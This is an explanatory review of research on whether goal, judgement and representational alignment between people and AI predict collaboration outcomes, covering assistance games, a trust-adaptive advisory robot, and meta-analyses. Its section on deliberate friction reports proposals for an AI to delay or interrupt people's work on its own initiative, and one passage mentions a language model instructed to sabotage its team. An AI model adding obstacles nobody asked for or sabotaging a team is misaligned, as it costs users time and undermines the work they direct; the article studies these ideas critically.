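# Does alignment between humans and AI predict how well they work together?

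## What does it mean for alignment to predict collaboration outcomes?

Human–AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a report or a piece of software. Alignment here means how closely the system's goals or judgements match the person's. Much research on AI assistants starts from the expectation that a closer match will help the two do better together. It is hard to say whether this is true, partly because researchers use "alignment" for several different quantities and define success in several different ways.

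*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple case, an AI assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The player has a plan of the finished house. The assistant can't see the plan and must infer from the player's moves which blocks belong where. In one episode it built the walls too tall. The player broke one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant then removed the others. Until then, it was in effect building a different house from the one the player wanted. Players needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. A better grasp of the goal plausibly saved work here, but it would less obviously help if the plan itself contained a mistake.

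### Three things called alignment

Goal alignment is how closely the objectives an AI pursues in a task match those of the person it works with. In Minecraft, the objective is to build a particular house. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) represents goals as numbers. In its reconnaissance game, a robot advises a player on whether to send in an armoured vehicle, which protects a soldier but takes time. A goal is a pair of weights, one on health and one on speed. A robot that puts a weight of 0.7 on health is well aligned with a player who does the same and badly aligned with one who puts 0.3 on it.

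Judgement agreement is how often the AI gives the same answer as the person, whether or not that answer is right. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) measures it by comparing the model's recommendation with the person's independent judgement in each case. Shared goals do not guarantee agreement. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic program may both aim for the right diagnosis and still interpret a scan differently.

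You also can't tell much about accuracy from agreement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts test questions into four groups: both right, both wrong, only the AI right, and only the human right. On yes-or-no questions, the human and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 80 out of 100 such questions right. They agree on all 100 if they miss the same 20, but on only 60 if their mistakes don't overlap. Their accuracy is the same either way, but one can correct the other only when their mistakes differ.

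Representational alignment is how similarly a person and a model judge which things are alike. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define it more broadly, as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate how alike pairs of things are, then checking whether the same pairs lie close together in the model's internal encoding. Two systems can give the same answers while working differently inside. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list into the same order by very different steps. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports that even small language models had internal representations close to human similarity judgements, while only the largest matched people as well in their answers.

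### What counts as doing well

The simplest measure is the task outcome, meaning accuracy, score or time. Many studies also ask people how well they think the work went, or how far they trust the system, but these ratings are poor substitutes for the outcome. When the robot in Bhat and colleagues' study adopted the player's weights, trust and perceived performance rose, but the score on the same missions did not change significantly. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, studied people who used a chatbot to analyse data and draw a chart. Among charts of equal quality, people who had longer exchanges with the chatbot were more confident in theirs (a correlation of +0.41).

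Amin and colleagues define trust as reliance, the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, whether or not it is correct. In their model, when a person is unsure about a case, this probability equals the rate at which the AI agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. The model therefore assumes that this agreement raises trust.

Then there is the choice of what to compare the pair with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses two terms here. Human augmentation means that the person with AI beats the person alone. Human–AI synergy means that the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) writes the stricter test as an inequality, in which L is the loss, or amount of error:

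L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 85% and the two together 80%, there is augmentation, because the pair beats the person alone, but no synergy, because it doesn't beat the better of the two. This pattern is the usual one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53). For the 171 effect sizes where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better partner by about a third of a standard deviation (−0.35). Neither figure measures alignment, but a study of alignment that compares the pair only with the person alone can find an improvement and miss that the AI would have done better without the person.

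### The assistance game

Bhat and colleagues give three decent reasons to expect goal alignment to help. First, earlier work found that agents which adapt to people can perform better. Second, people may trust a responsive agent more, and the team may gain from that trust. Third, a machine that acts among people has to be morally acceptable to them. They add that nobody had properly tested the assumption that goal alignment benefits the team. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) similarly remarks that many studies of representational alignment simply rely on the intuition that better alignment means better performance.

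*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this expectation a formal version, now usually called an assistance game. The two players, a human and a robot, share a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes and so defines their goal. The formula includes a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. At the start, the human learns θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. In each round, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Both therefore gain when the robot learns θ, which gives the human a reason to teach the robot.

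Their own example involves office supplies. The human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward for each batch is

θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to take the better option will conclude that θ is below 0.5. With no other information, it will use the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, a robot that takes this to mean she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own choice and gains 4.1 from the robot's. This works only if the robot interprets her choice correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot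 can conclude from an action also depends on the human's whole strategy.

The two players share a reward function from the first move, so in one sense their goals never differ. The robot's estimate of θ is what improves, and an experimenter can make that estimate better or worse. Once the robot is acting alone, more information about θ can never lower its expected reward, provided it uses the information well. This is a very strong case for a positive relation between alignment and collaboration outcomes.

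This result depends on two conditions. First, the game scores the outcome by the human's own wishes, so a robot that serves those wishes better scores better almost by definition. A hospital that scores diagnoses against biopsy results uses a different measure, which may not match the doctor's preferences. Second, the optimal pair of strategies requires that the players can coordinate perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this infeasible in reality and leave the coordination problem to later work.

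### What "predict" means: an invented example

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If alignment predicts outcomes in this sense, pairs with higher alignment tend to have better results. A monotonic relation is stricter, because more alignment must never bring a worse result. If scores went from 60 to 85 to 80 as alignment went from low to medium to high, the correlation would be positive but the relation would not be monotonic. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, argue that real collaborations often lack a stable monotonic relation between alignment and outcomes.

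A moderator is a condition that changes the size or the sign of a relation. The following figures are invented. On routine tasks, where the person's approach is sound and the AI's job is to carry it out, the average score rises from 60 to 80 as alignment goes from low to high. On error-correcting tasks, where the person has gone wrong and needs a partner who will notice, it falls from 80 to 60. A researcher who pools both kinds of task will get a result that depends on the mix:

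| Share of routine tasks | Average score, low alignment | Average score, high alignment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 25% | 75 | 65 | −10 |

The people and the AI are the same in every row. Three researchers could still report a benefit, no effect and a harm without any of them miscalculating. The middle row is the most misleading because a pooled change of zero looks like evidence that alignment does not matter, when in this example it changes the outcome by 20 points on every task.

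Real correlations do change sign in this way. Imai and colleagues compared the quality of finished work with the amount of interaction it took, rather than alignment with outcome. More interaction went with better work when people and an AI agent wrote up related research (+0.55), but with worse work for the data charts (−0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the variation in results across the studies they pooled comes from differences among the studies rather than chance in sampling, so the average result is a poor guide to any particular job.

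Alignment can also predict success without causing it. A person and an AI will both tend to be right on easy questions, so they will often agree and score well even if their agreement contributes nothing. To learn whether alignment itself helps, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the tasks the same.

### Why goal alignment is hard to measure

Agreement between two lists of answers is easy to count, but goals are much harder to determine. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems at work need an explicit, lasting record of what people are trying to achieve, and explains why no such record exists.

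People tend to leave their goals unspoken. Someone who asks for a summary of a report may want it for a meeting, a proposal or a new colleague, and each calls for a different summary. People often could not state the goal fully even if asked. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important. Goals are also nested. The summary may serve a meeting that serves a larger project, and a step that advances one goal can set back another. An AI can do exactly what was requested and still miss the purpose, so a measure of goal alignment has to specify which level of goal it covers.

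Behaviour and conversation are also only indirect evidence of a person's goals. Most of the data a system could learn from, such as past documents, messages and meetings, concerns what the person has already done rather than what they want next. Verified records of people's true goals are rare, and self-reports are an imperfect check when the goals are incomplete.

Experimenters have ways around this, but each has limits. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned a house plan as the goal, so the goal was known exactly, but this leaves out people who do not yet know what they want. Bhat and colleagues asked players to set a slider between health and time before each mission, and also had the robot infer the weights from the players' choices. This works for two competing aims in a game, but it is hard to see how a slider could represent the aims of a research project.

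Goals also change during the work. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a user who asks for a poem about "an animal", sees a draft about a dog, and realises that the animal should be a pet. The user had no such wish at the first message, so an assistant could not have matched it. Goals can shift more over months, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that these shifts break evaluations that assume fixed preferences. The 2016 assistance game made the same assumption, since its θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the hidden objective vary from round to round, but the human still observes it each time, which the user with the poem could not do.

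*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) proposes, as theory rather than as an experimental finding, that the goal a person endorses at the end of a long exchange may depend on which proposals the AI happened to make. Two people who began with similar aims could then end up with different ones. A close match at the end of a session could therefore mean either that the assistant worked out what the person wanted or that the person came to want what the assistant made.

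## Why might closer alignment fail to bring better results?

An assistant can understand exactly what a person wants and still help them produce something mediocre. For this reason, Li and colleagues doubt that there is a stable relation between alignment and the quality of the result. They treat these two and the process of working together as separate. A team that agrees on everything may work smoothly and still produce an average solution, while one that begins with misunderstandings may reach an excellent solution after several detours. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to test it.

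### Work as a path across a disk

In the picture, the problem is at the centre of a flat disk, at a point called the problem root. The edge, called the solution circle, contains every possible finished solution. A collaboration is a path from the centre to the edge.

Two numbers describe the position of the work at any moment. The depth, or distance from the root at the centre, is how much of the job is done, from 0% at the root to 100% at the edge. The angle is the choice of approach. Suppose a designer and an AI are making a web page to sell a travel kettle. They could build the page around a large photograph, a comparison with rival kettles, or answers to customers' questions. Each approach lies in a different direction, and the page is half finished when the work is halfway to the edge in any of them.

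Along the path, the partners can stall, move back towards the centre when they scrap work, or branch and try two directions at once. Distance from the centre measures how complete the page is, so all finished pages, good or bad, lie on the same circle. In this picture, quality depends only on where the path meets the circle.

The partners' intents shape the path of their work. Li and colleagues separate explicit intents, which a partner has expressed, from implicit ones, such as unspoken preferences and know-how. Each partner can respond only to what the other has expressed, and even that can be ambiguous, since "I'm okay with that" may mean support or reluctant compliance. A useful measure of alignment also has to record stance as well as similarity of content, because "I support Plan A" and "I oppose Plan A" are close in content but push the work in opposite directions.

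### Three levels of alignment

Contextual alignment means the partners understand each other. Suppose the designer asks for a "clean" page, meaning one with little text, and the AI takes this to mean tidy code. They can't agree or disagree about the page because they are talking about different things. Li and colleagues think collaboration cannot begin without contextual alignment.

Such misunderstandings are common, but they often delay the work without ending it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations and found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, or about a fifth of all conversations, the user had left the request underspecified and the AI had then misinterpreted it. Where users directly repaired a problem, 61.8%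 of the conversations ended productively.

Radial alignment means the partners agree about what would bring the work closer to completion. If the AI treats the text as final and begins the layout while the designer wants to discard the text, the work stalls or goes backwards. Going backwards also reopens choices the partners had already settled.

Angular alignment means that the person and the AI agree about the approach. If both want a page built around a photograph, they pursue that idea directly. If one wants a photograph and the other a diagram, they are more likely to branch and try both. A remark that takes no clear side can also affect what they try next. A comment about the lighting in the photograph adds detail to the existing approach, while a question about how the page looks on a phone may start a new one.

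Angular alignment is closer to judgement agreement than to goal alignment. The designer and the AI may both want to sell as many kettles as possible but disagree about the angle. The case for some divergence therefore does not depend on the partners having conflicting objectives.

### How two intents become one decision

When partners disagree, something has to determine how much each view counts. Li and colleagues describe this as giving each intent a weight, and they treat ignoring a view as giving it a weight of zero. They provide no formula, but a simple one shows why the weights matter. Suppose the designer scores the photograph page 8 and the comparison page 5, while the AI scores them 4 and 9. If the designer's view has weight w and the AI's has weight 1 − w, the combined scores are

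photograph: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

comparison: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

The photograph wins whenever the weight w is above 0.625. It wins 7.2 to 5.8 at a weight of 0.8 and loses 7 to 6 at 0.5. The partners are equally misaligned in both cases but end up with different pages.

Under structured allocation, rank or a rule fixes in advance how much each partner's view counts, as when a manager decides or the group votes. Work can then go ahead even when alignment is poor, because the partners don't have to persuade each other. The danger is nominal collaboration, in which a partner takes part but has no influence. Under negotiated allocation, the partners work out whose view should count as they go. Alignment matters much more in this case, because badly aligned partners may go back and forth or reach deadlock.

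People usually set the weights, meaning how much say they and the AI each have, and can change them as they work. A programmer might give a coding agent full permission to act, then take back control when the stakes rise. Li and colleagues cite "vibe coding", in which a person describes software in ordinary language and an AI writes it, as work that produces usable results despite imperfect alignment. They argue that alignment mainly affects how much effort decisions take and how stable they are, while the weights determine which approaches remain.

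Negotiation can also fail without deadlock. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four language models discussed problems for four rounds and then voted. The teams tended to average expert and non-expert views, even when they knew which member was the expert. On five standard AI benchmarks, they fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, and more compromise was associated with worse results. These teams settled too readily on a middle position, whereas Li and colleagues expect AI teams without fixed weights to oscillate. The vote also guaranteed an answer. Because the teams compromised, a member instructed to sabotage them did little damage. No humans took part, so this is only indirect evidence about a person working with an AI.

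### Two ways to make the same page

Suppose the designer and the AI both favour the photograph. The AI writes a draft, the designer approves it, and they finish in 40 minutes. All three levels of alignment hold throughout. The page looks good, but it has no information on whether the kettle works on foreign voltages, which many visitors want to know. Li and colleagues call this premature convergence, meaning that the partners settle on an approach before looking properly at the alternatives.

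Now suppose the AI replies that a table of countries and voltages would help more than a photograph, but the designer doubts it. They make two drafts, scrap half of one, and finish after 100 minutes with a smaller photograph and a table. The extra hour went to coordination, which can take time even when partners share a goal. If 20 of every 1,000 visitors buy a kettle from the first page and 25 from the second, the extra hour is probably worthwhile for a page that will stay up for a year, but not for one that will come down tomorrow.

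The AI could just as easily have been wrong. The table might put visitors off, so that the second page sells to only 18 in every 1,000 after an hour of extra work. The example shows that close alignment can lead to a worse result, but not that it usually does.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position, arguing for "interactive and complementary alignment". It calls for researchers to study the whole course of the work, during which both the person and the model change, rather than how well the model satisfies fixed preferences. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), a study of AI image-making, remarks that coding agents lead developers to settle on early choices too soon. Both papers give further reason to take premature convergence seriously, but neither establishes how often it happens.

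### What the geometry cannot establish

Li and colleagues claim that process and outcome are "structurally decoupled", which is a stronger claim than that a smooth process can end badly. They deduce this from the fact that distance and angle are independent in polar coordinates. This is the weakest step in the argument, because how a diagram is drawn is not evidence about real teams. Distance and quality are separate in their diagram because they defined distance as completion, regardless of quality. If distance from the centre instead stood for quality achieved so far, progress and quality would be the same thing.

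Two coordinates can be independent, in the sense that any value of one can go with any value of the other, and still be correlated in practice. Latitude and longitude are independent in this sense, but Italy runs from north-west to south-east, so its northern towns tend to lie further west. Similarly, straight paths across the disk could mostly end at good solutions, or mostly at bad ones. You would have to look at actual collaborations to find out.

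Li and colleagues say that the outcome depends on which alternatives the partners keep, not on whether their path is straight or winding. But partners who never branch have fewer alternatives to keep, so if premature convergence harms results, the path does affect the outcome.

The claim avoids this problem if it means only that a smooth process can end in a poor result and a difficult one in a good result. That is surely right, but it can be true even if alignment and outcomes have a strong positive correlation. To show that alignment has no stable positive relation to outcomes, researchers would need to find factors that make the relation disappear or reverse. Li and colleagues call the geometry a "structural metaphor" and say it needs better measures before anyone can use it for quantitative analysis.

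### What would count against it

Once the claims are separated from the disk, researchers could test several of them. They would need to log every draft and decision, including abandoned ones, and ask each partner for a preferred approach before any discussion. They would also need quality ratings from judges who did not know how each team had worked.

| Claim | What to vary or record | Result that would count against it |
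|---|---|---|
| The shape of the path does not predict quality | Branches, reversals and blind quality ratings | Features of the path predict the ratings within the same task |
| Close alignment causes premature convergence | Initial agreement on the approach, and the number of approaches tried | Aligned partners try just as many, or trying fewer does no harm |
| Moderate divergence beats both extremes | At least three levels of disagreement, introduced early or late | Quality falls steadily as disagreement grows |
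| Alignment matters more under negotiation | Alignment and the decision rule, varied separately | Misalignment is equally costly under both rules |

There is already evidence against the claim about the shape of the path. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) represented each turn of a discussion as a point in a space of meanings, so the whole discussion formed a path. They measured nine features of the path, such as its length and how often it revisited earlier ground. Five judges rated the final ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had produced them. Path features alone accounted for 11.6% of the variation in creativity among human teams and 8.6% among teams of language models. In both groups, wide-ranging discussions were associated with more creative ideas.

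These are correlations, but Hu and colleagues also varied how the AI teams worked. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents averaged a creativity score of 0.212 without discussion and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with earlier ones. For o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the same change raised the score only from 0.322 to 0.343. The process can therefore change the outcome, by an amount that depends on the model, so strict decoupling of the two looks false, at least for these tasks. The study had no mixed teams of people and AI, and it did not vary alignment.

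The claim about moderate divergence has a longer history in research on human teams. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, pooled studies of conflict and team performance, focusing on task conflict, or disagreement about the content and goals of the work. A 2003 analysis had put the correlation between task conflict and performance at −0.23, and a larger one in 2012 put it at −0.01. The new analysis again finds a negative relation on average. It also finds a negative relation for status conflict, where members compete over rank. This kind of conflict looks a lot like a struggle over weights.

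This is strong evidence against a general rule that disagreement helps, but it isn't conclusive. The relation for task conflict varied substantially between situations, and teams that are doing badly may argue more as a result. An average can also hide a relation that rises and then falls. *Task conflict and team creativity* (2010) examined 71 information technology project teams in the greater China region and found that creativity was highest at moderate levels of task conflict. This pattern was strongest early in a project, and conflict had no relation to creativity later on. That fits the advice from Li and colleagues to preserve some divergence at the start, but the study concerns creativity in one kind of team, and all the members were human.

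### Deliberate friction

If partners tend to converge too early, one remedy is to slow them down. Li and colleagues propose that an AI should introduce "strategic friction" at critical points, and explain it, rather than simply defer to people. They suggest delaying confirmation of an important choice, or giving someone the role of prompting reflection. In the kettle example, the AI might ask the designer why a visitor might leave without buying, before the designer commits to the photograph. Li and colleagues would also let teams switch between ways of setting weights, using firmer rules when partners are going in circles and looser ones when they are agreeing too fast. Teams would keep abandoned drafts for later use, so that going backwards need not count as failure.

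However, friction can also be pure waste. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) asked six designers to develop ideas with an AI tool that sometimes hid every second word, revealed its text slowly, or described its idea in a cryptic metaphor. One designer found the metaphors liberating. Another, who had copied the AI's text word for word when there was no friction, called the obstacles "just annoying" and wanted to move on. The people who most need friction may therefore be the least willing to put up with it. The study only suggests this, because it was small and all participants met the conditions in the same order.

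In the Claude.ai conversations, where nobody had added friction on purpose, its value depended partly on how users responded. According to Shao and colleagues, 81.5% of the conversations in which users challenged the model's reasoning ended productively. When users had to rephrase a request after removing an image, 40.4% ended unproductively. An automated classifier counted friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning, so these figures don't measure whether friction improved the finished work.

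*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate friction in an experiment where 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group had a standard chatbot from the start. For a second group, the chatbot acted only as a tutor until the person had stated a position and a supporting argument, after which it could write text for them. For a comparison group, the chatbot could write text after a matched delay, whatever the person had written by then. A fourth group worked without AI. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages, some of which contained errors.

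People who had to start on their own spent 4.77 minutes longer on the essay than those with the standard chatbot, and reported more effort. They then judged the passages 4.80 minutes faster, so the total time was almost identical. They also judged the passages 2.88 minutes faster than the group with the matched delay, which suggests that the early thinking mattered more than the wait. This comparison is less reliable because Su and colleagues recruited the delay group separately, and 14 of its members did not get the feature because of a timer fault.

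The friction moved effort from one stage to another without increasing the total. Overall accuracy in judging the passages did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither satisfaction nor the sense of owning the essay improved significantly. Although the friction was meant to widen people's thinking, the essays written with it contained fewer counterarguments than those written with the standard chatbot. The experiment tested restricted access rather than an AI that disagrees, so it is more relevant to the general idea than to the exact proposal.

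AI developers could limit the waste by using friction sparingly. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025), which trains models to interject in collaborative tasks, warns that too much friction could halt the work and that misleading friction could derail it. It suggests interrupting only when the task is at risk of failure, or at most once in a fixed number of turns. But premature convergence gives few signs of risk. While the designer and the AI are happily finishing the photograph page, their conversation looks much the same as it would if the photograph were the best choice. With a fixed limit, the AI doesn't have to tell these cases apart, but it will also interrupt people who are already on the right path.

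## Does a team do better when the AI adopts the person's goals?

In the kettle example, the designer and the AI shared the goal of selling kettles and differed only about how to do it. An AI's goals can also differ from a person's. Very few researchers have changed an AI's goals while keeping the task the same to test whether a team does better when the AI adopts the person's goals. In the most direct test so far, people trusted a robot much more when it adopted their priorities, but only if its initial guess about those priorities was poor. Their scores did not change significantly in either case.

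Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, using the reconnaissance game described earlier. A robot advises a player on whether to protect a soldier with an armoured vehicle, and the player makes the final decision. Each mission covers 40 sites in a town, some of which hide gunmen, and a drone reports the chance of a threat at each one. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. The robot also has some information about the sites that the player lacks, so its advice could be useful even to a player who knows what they want.

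Each partner's goal is again a pair of weights, w on health and 1 − w on time:

reward = −w × health cost − (1 − w) × time cost

The game has no correct set of weights, because Bhat and colleagues told players to protect the soldier and finish quickly but let them decide how much each goal mattered. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, points out that matching weights is enough for alignment in this game because the player and the robot choose from the same two actions. It would not be enough if they had separate jobs.

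### When different goals lead to different advice

Two partners with different weights will often want the same thing anyway. Take a single site, and suppose that an injury and a deployment each cost 10, as in the project's simulations. If the chance of a threat is p, the vehicle costs 10(1 − w) for certain, and going without it costs 10wp on average. The vehicle is therefore worth using when

p > (1 − w) / w

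| Weight on health | Use the vehicle when the chance of a threat is above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 or less | never |

Suppose the player's weight is 0.8 and the robot's is 0.6. They disagree only when the chance of a threat is between 0.25 and 0.67. At 0.4, the player expects to lose 2 with the vehicle and 3.2 without it, while the robot calculates losses of 4 and 2.4, so only the player would use it. At 0.1 both would go without the vehicle, and at 0.9 both would use it. In the simulations, the drone's readings peak at 0.1 for empty sites and 0.9 for occupied ones, so this pair would seldom disagree.

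If both weights were 0.1 lower, at 0.7 for the player and 0.5 for the robot, the gap between their goals would be the same size as before, but they would disagree at every site where the chance of a threat is above 0.43, including nearly all the dangerous ones. The distance between two sets of goals is therefore a poor guide to how often the partners will disagree, unless you also know what decisions they will face.

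The actual robot also accounted for how its advice at one site would affect the player's trust, and therefore the player's choices, at later sites.

### How the robot learned

Each player completed three missions with three versions of the robot, in an order that varied between players. The non-learner kept its own goals and assumed the player shared them. The non-adaptive learner estimated the player's weight and used it to predict the player's choices, but still gave advice according to its own goals. The adaptive learner also estimated the player's weight, and adopted it. Comparing the two learners separates the effect of adopting someone's goals from the effect of knowing them.

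Both learners inferred the weight from the player's choices. Their model assumes that a person with trust t, a number between 0 and 1, follows the advice with probability t. Otherwise the person chooses independently, and is more likely to pick the action with the higher expected reward. If q is the chance that they would pick the recommended action on their own, the total chance of agreement is

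t + (1 − t) × q

For each possible weight, the robot calculates how likely the player's choice would have been. It then uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the weights that make that choice more likely.

Suppose the robot considers weights of 0.8 and 0.6 equally likely, trust is 0.6, and the chance of a threat is 0.4. The robot advises going without the vehicle. With the simulation's settings, if the player uses the vehicle anyway, the probability that the weight is 0.8 rises from 50% to 82%. If the player follows the advice, that probability falls only to 43%. Agreement is weaker evidence because a trusting person may follow advice they would not have chosen themselves, so the robot learns less from people who trust it more.

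The model estimates trust from a running count of successes and failures. After each site, the robot checks whether the action it recommended turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the player's own weights. If it did, the robot adds to the success count, and if not, to the failure count. Expected trust is the success count divided by the sum of both counts. With 6 successes and 4 failures, it is 0.6. A success worth 1 would raise it to 7/11, or 0.64, while a failure worth 2 would lower it to 6/12, or 0.5. The amounts added for a success and a failure differ from person to person.

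### More trust, but no clear gain in score

The two experiments differed in the robot's first guess about players' weights. In one, with 30 students, Bhat and colleagues gave the robot a good guess, which they had estimated from earlier players of the same game at the same university. This guess favoured health. In the other, with 24 students, the robot began by treating every weight as equally likely.

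| Starting guess and measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good: agreements out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Good: willingness to rely (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Good: mission score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed: agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
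| Uninformed: willingness to rely (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Uninformed: mission score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed guess, adopting the player's goals raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65 and agreements from 28 to 36. Players also reported a lower workload and less frustration, and thought they performed better. The robot that learned their weight without adopting it did barely better than the one that learned nothing. Players apparently cared about the robot's advice rather than how well it could predict them.

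With the good guess, the adaptive robot had little to correct, and trust and agreement were almost the same for all three versions. However, players were significantly less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments made it seem unpredictable. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the result and did not test it.

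The scores moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, and neither trend was statistically significant. In a later chapter, Bhat and colleagues explain that players usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices, and got similar results, whichever robot advised them. Agreement rose because the adaptive robot's advice moved towards what players were going to do anyway.

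That chapter reports the experiment with the uninformed guess again rather than a third experiment, so counting it as a replication would count the same people twice. Its user study has 24 participants with the same average age and the same number of women as that experiment, and every mean in its results table is identical.

### What 54 people can rule out

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, especially in samples this small. The published means and test statistic for the good-guess experiment give a rough 95% interval for the difference between the adaptive robot and the non-learner, from a loss of about 11.5 points with the adaptive robot to a gain of 0.2. A substantial benefit is therefore unlikely in that setting, but substantial harm is quite possible.

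Bhat and colleagues do not report the statistic for the score with the uninformed guess. If players were about as consistent from one mission to the next as in the other experiment, the interval would run from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 12. These data cannot exclude a gain of 10 points, which would matter to anyone using such a robot.

Bhat and colleagues' scoring method should have favoured the adaptive robot. They scored each mission by the percentages of health and time left, weighted by the slider that the player set beforehand, so a robot that served the player's priorities was working to raise the score.

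But a player could also change the score without playing any differently. Suppose a mission ends with 40% of health and 70% of the time left. It scores 46 if the player gave health a weight of 0.8, and 61 if the weight was 0.3. Since players set the slider again before each mission, some of the variation in scores may reflect changes in what they said they wanted.

The formula may also have made differences in people's weights matter little. Fifteen seconds is 1% of the 25-minute mission, and 5 points is 5% of the soldier's health if full health is 100. With those figures, a player with a weight of 0.8 scores better by using the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.05, and a player with a weight of 0.6 whenever it is above 0.13. Two people with quite different priorities should therefore act alike at almost every site.

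Scores differed most between the experiments. The non-learner averaged 61.5 with the good guess and 45.9 with the uninformed one, a gap of 15.6 points (rough 95% interval 6 to 25). Bhat and colleagues say the non-learner's goals were already close to the players' in the good-guess experiment, so the gap is what you would expect if a robot with roughly the right priorities helps people score better.

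This is weak evidence, because Bhat and colleagues did not assign people to the two experiments at random. The adaptive robot's results also make it harder to interpret. When that robot started from the uninformed guess, it should have adjusted to the players' goals during the mission, and players agreed with it at 36 of the 40 sites, yet it averaged only 51.6. Some other difference between the groups, such as where they set their sliders, may explain part of the gap.

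### Misalignment matters more when the danger is high

Bhat and colleagues also simulated missions in which the chance of a threat at each site was either 0.3 or 0.7. When they paired a cautious person with a risk-taking robot, trust fell sharply at 0.7 but much less at 0.3. The calculation for a single site suggests this is because the partners disagree mainly where a threat is likely, and a dangerous town has more of those sites. Both would skip the vehicle at a site that looks safe.

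Adapting to the person helped only some of the simulated people. The non-adaptive robot gave health a weight of 0.5 and usually advised going without the vehicle. People who gave health a weight below 0.5 already wanted to do that, so they trusted both robots about equally. People who gave health a weight above 0.5 trusted the adaptive robot more, especially when threats were common.

In one case, trust was low even though the person and the robot had the same goals, because both were extremely cautious. Suppose both have a weight of 0.9 and the chance of a threat is 0.2. Using the vehicle carries a penalty of 1, and going without it carries an average penalty of 1.8, so both should want the vehicle. But four out of five such sites have no threat, and the simulated person judges the advice by what happened. The robot therefore seems overcautious most of the time and loses trust, even though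 it recommends what the person's own goals require. Bhat and colleagues conclude that full alignment may not be best with very risk-averse people, and that a middle ground deserves study.

The researchers wrote the rule for how these simulated people lose trust, so the simulation shows what that rule implies rather than how real people behave. The researchers' user study had gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites and no low-risk version, so it could not show whether alignment matters less when there is less danger.

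### When the robot starts from the wrong guess

The adaptive robot had 40 sites in which to correct a poor guess, but in many tasks the AI has much less time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyses a building task in which a robot may be unable to recover from a poor guess. The analysis involved no human participants, but the argument is only a few lines of arithmetic.

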